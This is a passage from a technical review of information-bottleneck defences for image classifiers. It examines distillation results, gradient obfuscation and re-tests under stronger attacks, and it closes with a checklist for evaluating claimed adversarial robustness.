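The method is limited as a bottleneck because z can still contain much that is irrelevant to the class. The shared information includes everything that the attack leaves intact, such as the background. Another limit is that the shared information depends on the attack that produced x′, and a different attack might alter details that this one left alone.

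### Bottleneck distillation

In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network, which is usually larger. Kuang and colleagues (2023) combined distillation with adversarial training. Their student learns from a robust teacher's class probabilities and also matches the teacher's hidden layers on attacked images. They present learning from the probabilities as the label term of the information bottleneck, and matching the hidden layers as its compression term.

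*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) adds a second teacher, trained only on clean images, to recover some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. The student learns from the clean teacher's probabilities on clean images and the robust teacher's on attacked images, with weights of 0.1 and 0.9. In the version called joint distillation, the student also matches the hidden layers of both teachers, and learned weights determine how strongly each teacher layer influences each student layer.

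On CIFAR-10, both teachers are WideResNet-34-10 networks with 46 million parameters each, and the student is a ResNet-18 with 11 million. The table compares joint distillation with other methods, including RSLAD, which distils a robust teacher's probabilities without a bottleneck.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.40 | 47.76 | 25.48 |
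| TRADES | 83.51 | 49.75 | 24.94 |
| HBaR | 85.07 | 49.75 | 25.25 |
| RSLAD | 83.40 | 51.49 | 28.39 |
| Bottleneck distillation, one teacher | 83.62 | 51.78 | 29.04 |
| Joint distillation, two teachers | 84.02 | 51.89 | 28.79 |

Joint distillation is 2.1 points more robust than TRADES on CIFAR-10, but RSLAD, another distillation method, is already 1.7 points more robust than TRADES. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning from a robust teacher. The compression term also does not measure how much the hidden representation depends on the input. A student that copies its teacher's hidden layers keeps any irrelevant information they contain.

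The advantage of a second teacher is small too. Takahashi and colleagues judge the methods by the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy, which is low if either accuracy is low. In the main comparison, this mean under AutoAttack is 64.16 for joint distillation and 63.96 for one teacher. But when they lowered the weight on attacked images from 0.9 to 0.85, the one-teacher method reached 64.19, with an AutoAttack accuracy of 52.07%. They report no standard deviations, so these differences could be noise. Distillation also takes about 1.5 times as long with the second teacher.

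HBaR's results in this table are less favourable than those from Wang and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, HBaR has the same AutoAttack accuracy as TRADES and higher clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it is slightly less robust than PGD training. Takahashi and colleagues do not say which form of adversarial training they combined with HBaR, or whether they trained the network themselves.

### The scale of the gains on CIFAR-10

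The highest AutoAttack accuracy in these comparisons on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 is about 53.5%, reached by HBaR with TRADES on WideResNet-28-10 and by one-teacher bottleneck distillation with a 21-million-parameter student. By 2024, the best models on RobustBench had passed 70%, using much larger networks and millions of generated training images. None of the comparisons above adds a penalty to such a model, so it is unknown whether a penalty would still raise accuracy by even half a point.

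## Re-tests with stronger attacks

Without adversarial training, HBaR and IB-RAR reach 34.85% and 35.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, an attack that can overstate robustness. Stronger attacks on VIB and CEB removed most of their previously reported robustness. IB-RAR's own designers ran an attack that cut its accuracy by more than half. The available figures don't show how much of HBaR's 34.85% reflects real robustness.

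### How a network can mislead an attack

PGD works when the gradient at an image points towards a nearby region that the network misclassifies. Gradient obfuscation stops the gradient from pointing there but does not move the region further away.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner analysed this failure in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and found it in seven of nine defences from one conference that year. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen more defences, whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks (attacks tailored to a particular defence). *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes the same cycle of proposed and broken defences, and counts adversarial training among the few that have held up.

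The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three causes:

- shattered gradients, where part of the defence has no usable derivative or numerical errors make the gradient wrong;
- stochastic gradients, where randomness in the defence changes the gradient from one evaluation to the next;
- exploding or vanishing gradients, which often arise when a defence runs a network repeatedly on its own output.

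VIB and CEB add noise, so their gradients are stochastic. HBaR and IB-RAR add none, but a very confident network can still cause numerical errors in the gradient. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value, so a small gradient doesn't weaken the attack unless it rounds to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct class's score exceeds all the others by about 17, its probability rounds to exactly 1, and the part of the gradient that would lower its score becomes zero. At a lead of about 100, the rest of the gradient also rounds to zero. AutoAttack includes a loss based on raw scores partly to avoid this problem.

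### The standard signs

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, list the five signs that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner identified:

1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
2. A black-box attack, which has no access to the network's gradients, succeeds more often than a white-box attack, which does.
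3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change sometimes fails.
4. Random changes reveal adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
5. A larger radius does not make the attack more successful.

When an attacker with more freedom or more information does no better than one with less, the stronger attacker must have searched badly. Obfuscation can also be partial. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), high accuracy under white-box attacks combined with only fair accuracy under black-box attacks points to a mixture of real robustness and misleading gradients.

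Restarting PGD from many random points is another check. Suppose every image has an adversarial example, but PGD finds it from only one starting point in ten. A single run leaves accuracy at 90%, while 50 independent runs leave it at 0.5%. If accuracy keeps falling as the number of restarts grows, accuracy after a single run is a poor measure of robustness.

### VIB on MNIST

Korshunova and colleagues rebuilt the MNIST experiment of Alemi and colleagues. Alemi, one of the method's inventors, took part in this critical re-test. They trained ten networks at each β, and clean accuracy was between 98.2% and 98.9%.

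Under FGSM, VIB again looked much more robust than an ordinary network. But its accuracy was above 10%, the level of chance, even at radius 0.5, where an attack can turn every image the same grey. FGSM had therefore evidently failed to find the changes that fool VIB.

The VIB networks with β = 0.01, the best setting under FGSM, fell to zero accuracy against 40-step PGD at radius 0.2 as the number of random starts increased. At radius 0.1, a third of the usual MNIST radius, enough restarts made the VIB networks less robust than the ordinary network. These results don't support the earlier claim that VIB protects an MNIST classifier.

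### CEB on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network supplied the bottleneck's input, and training lasted 1,000 epochs. Korshunova and colleagues first tested with 20-step PGD from a single start. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had scored 45.8% on the same test. Some ordinary networks, trained without a penalty or adversarial images, scored higher.

A stronger test combined three attacks:

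- AutoAttack's version of PGD with cross-entropy, using 5 restarts of 100 steps;
- the same algorithm with AutoAttack's loss on raw scores, again with 5 restarts of 100 steps;
- MultiTargeted, which directs PGD at one wrong class after another, using 10 restarts of 200 steps.

The accuracy of every ordinary network fell to zero. Changing only the attack can therefore reduce a network's accuracy from more than 45.8% to zero, even without a penalty that might be hiding the gradients.

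The CEB networks did better, but their results varied across random seeds. The best network, at ρ = 2, reached 15.8% accuracy, compared with 10% for a constant classifier. Korshunova and colleagues left out the runs that had collapsed to chance, so their plots make CEB training look more reliable than it was.

Plots of the loss around a few test images showed that, for the network that scored 15.8%, the surface was flat over much of the permitted region, which gives a gradient attack no slope to follow. Adversarially trained networks typically have smooth, sloping surfaces. Even 15.8% may therefore overstate the network's robustness, although the same plots suggest that CEB networks could resist changes much smaller than 8/255.

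This re-test is also relevant to penalties that shape class clusters, because CEB pulls together the representations of images in the same class. Tight, widely separated clusters can give the top class a large score lead over the others, which makes the cross-entropy gradient less useful to an attack. The defences of Mustafa and colleagues (2019) and Pang and colleagues (2020) use different losses, so CEB's result does not directly apply to them, but accuracy under PGD alone is weak evidence of robustness for any method of this type.

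Korshunova and colleagues call their experiments inconclusive on whether bottlenecks make a network any more robust than an undefended one. The gains on MNIST disappeared under stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, some CEB networks were clearly better than the baseline under the strongest attack, but nobody knows why only some were. Korshunova and colleagues suggest looking for training settings that reliably produce the better networks, and combining bottlenecks with adversarial training or with a penalty on the curvature of the loss.

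### Two toy problems

With real images, it is hard to tell a weak defence from a weak attack, so Korshunova and colleagues also built a problem with only two input features, x₁ and x₂. The label is −1 or +1. x₁ always has the label's sign and a size of up to 10, while x₂ has the label's sign 90% of the time and a size of up to 1. The ideal bottleneck would keep only the sign of x₁, which is one bit.

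The trained VIB classifier used both features, so an attacker could fool it just by shifting x₂ by 1 in the wrong direction. Korshunova and colleagues could not say whether the training algorithm, the approximate objective or the conflict between its two parts was responsible. One plausible reason is that when x₁ is close to zero, a classifier based on x₁ alone is unsure, and adding x₂ usually makes it more confident in the right answer, which lowers the cross-entropy loss.

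Another problem, taken from Tsipras and colleagues, has one feature that matches the label 95% of the time and 100 noisy features that are each weakly correlated with it. Each noisy feature has a mean of 0.3 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.6 can reverse the correlation of all 100 noisy features but cannot change the sign of the reliable one. VIB was more robust than an ordinary linear classifier on this problem, but only when it averaged its predictions over random draws of Z.

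The bottleneck is unlikely to help much in this case. The sign of the reliable feature contains 0.71 bits of information about the label. The sign of the average of the 100 noisy features is correct 99.87% of the time, so it contains 0.99 bits. Each sign contains one bit of information about the input, so the objective I(Z,Y) − βI(Z,X) is higher for the noisy average's sign at every β, even though that sign is fragile. Better optimisation would not fix this, because the objective measures only the amount of information, not how easily an attacker can change it.

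### IB-RAR under its designers' own attack

Xu and colleagues wrote an adaptive attack that uses PGD to increase IB-RAR's whole training loss, including the HSIC terms, rather than only the cross-entropy. The table gives accuracy in per cent for VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | PGD, 10 steps | Adaptive, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Adaptive, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IB-RAR, clean images | 35.86 | 15.38 | 31.37 | 22.64 |
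| PGD training | 42.26 | 45.06 | 42.01 | 44.71 |
| PGD training with IB-RAR | 45.03 | 45.97 | 44.60 | 45.60 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that IB-RAR is robust to this attack because the first network still beats one trained with cross-entropy alone. The same results can be read much less favourably. The HSIC terms don't measure whether the network's answer is wrong, so adding them to the attack's objective should weaken it, as it does on the two adversarially trained networks. On the network trained with clean images, adding them makes the attack far stronger, so the cross-entropy gradient must have been misleading.

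The results at different step counts support the same conclusion. Increasing ordinary PGD from 10 to 100 steps lowers the IB-RAR network's accuracy by 4.5 points and the PGD-trained network's by only 0.25. The adaptive attack gets weaker with more steps, perhaps because a longer search raises the HSIC part of the loss without changing the predicted class. An attacker would keep any misclassified input found during the search, so the IB-RAR network's robust accuracy is at most 15.38%, about 5 points above that of a constant classifier. The tests of this network did not include AutoAttack or restarts, which might lower the figure further.

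The CW column in the ResNet-18 results has a different problem. The attack clearly failed, so the column is not evidence of robustness. All six networks had adversarial training, three with IB-RAR and three without, and their accuracy under CW is within about 1 point of their clean accuracy. With plain PGD training, for example, accuracy is 75.05% on clean images and 74.09% under CW, but FAB lowers it to 42.26%. CW also failed on the baselines, so the penalty did not cause the failure. One possible cause is that the original form of CW trades the size of the change against success, and it returns almost unaltered images when success has too little weight.

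### HBaR's 34.85%

Wang and colleagues' baseline gives a reason to doubt HBaR's 34.85%. Under the same 20-step PGD attack, an ordinary ResNet-18 kept 8.57% accuracy, whereas Korshunova and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 networks all fell to zero under stronger attacks. PGD probably missed adversarial examples for most of the images in that 8.57%, and it may have missed more on HBaR. Training lasted 300 epochs, long enough for a network to become overconfident.

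The AutoAttack results for networks trained without attacked images appear only as curves. HBaR has higher accuracy than the other penalties almost everywhere on these curves, but it is still easy to fool if every method's accuracy is close to zero at a perturbation size of 8/255.

The four-animal test by Miklautz and colleagues gives some idea of the likely drop. At radius 2/255, HBaR's advantage over cross-entropy shrank from 7.7 points under PGD to 4.3 under AutoAttack, while weight decay's grew. HBaR still helped under the stronger attack, but testing with PGD had overstated the benefit. The gains from adding HBaR to adversarial training are more reliable because Wang and colleagues measured them with AutoAttack.

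Neither the HBaR paper nor the IB-RAR paper cites the re-test by Korshunova and colleagues. Wang and colleagues warn that they cannot guarantee robustness against new, well-designed attacks and that users may become overconfident. For safety-critical systems, they propose testing models against the latest attacks and updating them every year. They also released their code and robust models, which makes it easier for others to run such tests.

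### Sanity checks for a causal bottleneck

Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022) respond to the re-test in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, giving gradient obfuscation in earlier bottlenecks as one motive for their method, CausalIB. CausalIB builds on VIB and adds extra noise to the features. For each noise draw, it divides the change in the output by the size of the noise to estimate how strongly the features affect the output. A penalty then pushes these estimates to agree across draws. The noise is independent of an image's style, so an effect that stays the same across draws should reflect content rather than style.

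Hua and colleagues list four checks to show that CausalIB does not obfuscate gradients. Two of them are the same check: accuracy is higher under FGSM than under PGD. The others are that accuracy is higher under black-box attacks than under white-box attacks, and that it falls to chance or below at a very large radius. Here are their CIFAR-10 results for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, in per cent at radius 8/255.

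| Training | Clean | FGSM, white-box | FGSM, black-box | PGD, white-box | PGD, black-box | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.06 | 30.48 | 31.60 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.0 |
| VIB | 91.93 | 41.89 | 39.40 | 22.81 | 23.31 | 18.60 |
| CausalIB | 91.76 | 54.11 | 56.36 | 35.89 | 36.02 | 28.7 |
| PGD training | 85.39 | 65.91 | – | 61.20 | – | – |

CausalIB passes the black-box check under PGD by 0.13 points, far less than the black-box figure's standard deviation of 1.51. VIB fails the check under FGSM. The margin is also tiny for the undefended network, so the black-box attack may have been very similar to the white-box one. If so, the check could hardly detect anything.

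The PGD-trained network's 61.20% is also doubtful. It is more than 10 points above what Wang and colleagues report for PGD training with WideResNet-28-10, a far stronger architecture, under an attack with the same number of steps and the same radius. Hua and colleagues probably used a weaker PGD attack.

AutoAttack lowers CausalIB's accuracy by another 7 points, to 28.7%, which is still well above chance. On MNIST, CausalIB scores 95.10% under AutoAttack, but the attack's radius is 8/255, about a tenth of the usual 0.3. The PGD test on MNIST used a radius of 50/255.

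The CIFAR-10 result would be the best evidence that a bottleneck can help without adversarial training, but the network is noisy, and Hua and colleagues do not report an attack with expectation over transformation (EoT). An attack on a noisy network should use EoT, which averages the gradient over many noise draws before each step. Without it, each step follows the gradient from a single draw, so the attack's direction varies randomly between steps.

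Popovic and colleagues show how much this can matter. They studied parametric noise injection, a defence that adds noise of learned strength to a network's weights or layer outputs. It shows none of the five standard signs. They trained ResNet-50 networks adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them using ten-step PGD with five restarts, with and without averaging over 25 noise draws.

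| Network | Radius | Clean | PGD | PGD with EoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 2/255 | 82.90 | 65.44 | – |
| Noise in the weights | 2/255 | 83.16 | 70.26 | 62.70 |
| No noise | 4/255 | 78.12 | 50.94 | – |
| Noise in the weights | 4/255 | 82.02 | 60.60 | 44.50 |

At radius 4/255, the noise seems to add 9.7 points of robustness, but when the attack averages the gradients, the noisy network is 6.4 points less robust than the plain one. The same reversal occurred under PGD with other noise placements and with a transformer network. A defence that shows one of the five signs probably obfuscates gradients, though a defence may also do so without showing any. Popovic and colleagues add that even EoT may not reveal every case of obfuscation.

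CausalIB's checks therefore don't rule out that its noise accounts for much of the 28.7%. AutoAttack's Square Attack is somewhat less prone to this error because it uses no gradients, but it still has to compare noisy outputs.

### A minimum test for a new penalty

These cases suggest what a designer should do before claiming that a penalty makes a classifier robust:

1. Attack an ordinary network of the same architecture with the same settings. At the usual radius its accuracy should be close to zero, and if it isn't, the attack is too weak to test anything else.
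2. Increase the steps and restarts of PGD until accuracy stops falling.
3. Run the standard AutoAttack at the usual radius. Croce and Hein score it by the worst case, so an image counts as robust only if it withstands all four attacks, and the same rule should cover every other attack in the evaluation.
4. Raise the radius until accuracy reaches zero. On the way, it should not exceed chance at a radius that permits an all-grey image.
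5. If the network uses noise, average the gradient over many draws, and report results with the noise switched off as well.
6. Write an adaptive attack. For a penalty on hidden layers, one option is to push an image's representation towards the centre of another class, using raw distances instead of probabilities.
7. Train several networks from different seeds and report all of them, including those that collapse, with their clean accuracy and the constant-classifier level.

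The adaptive attack is the hardest to specify in advance. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they tested, and concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AutoAttack does not replace them. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench lists a model's best known robust accuracy, from any attack, beside its AutoAttack accuracy. When the two differ, the lower figure is the one to use.
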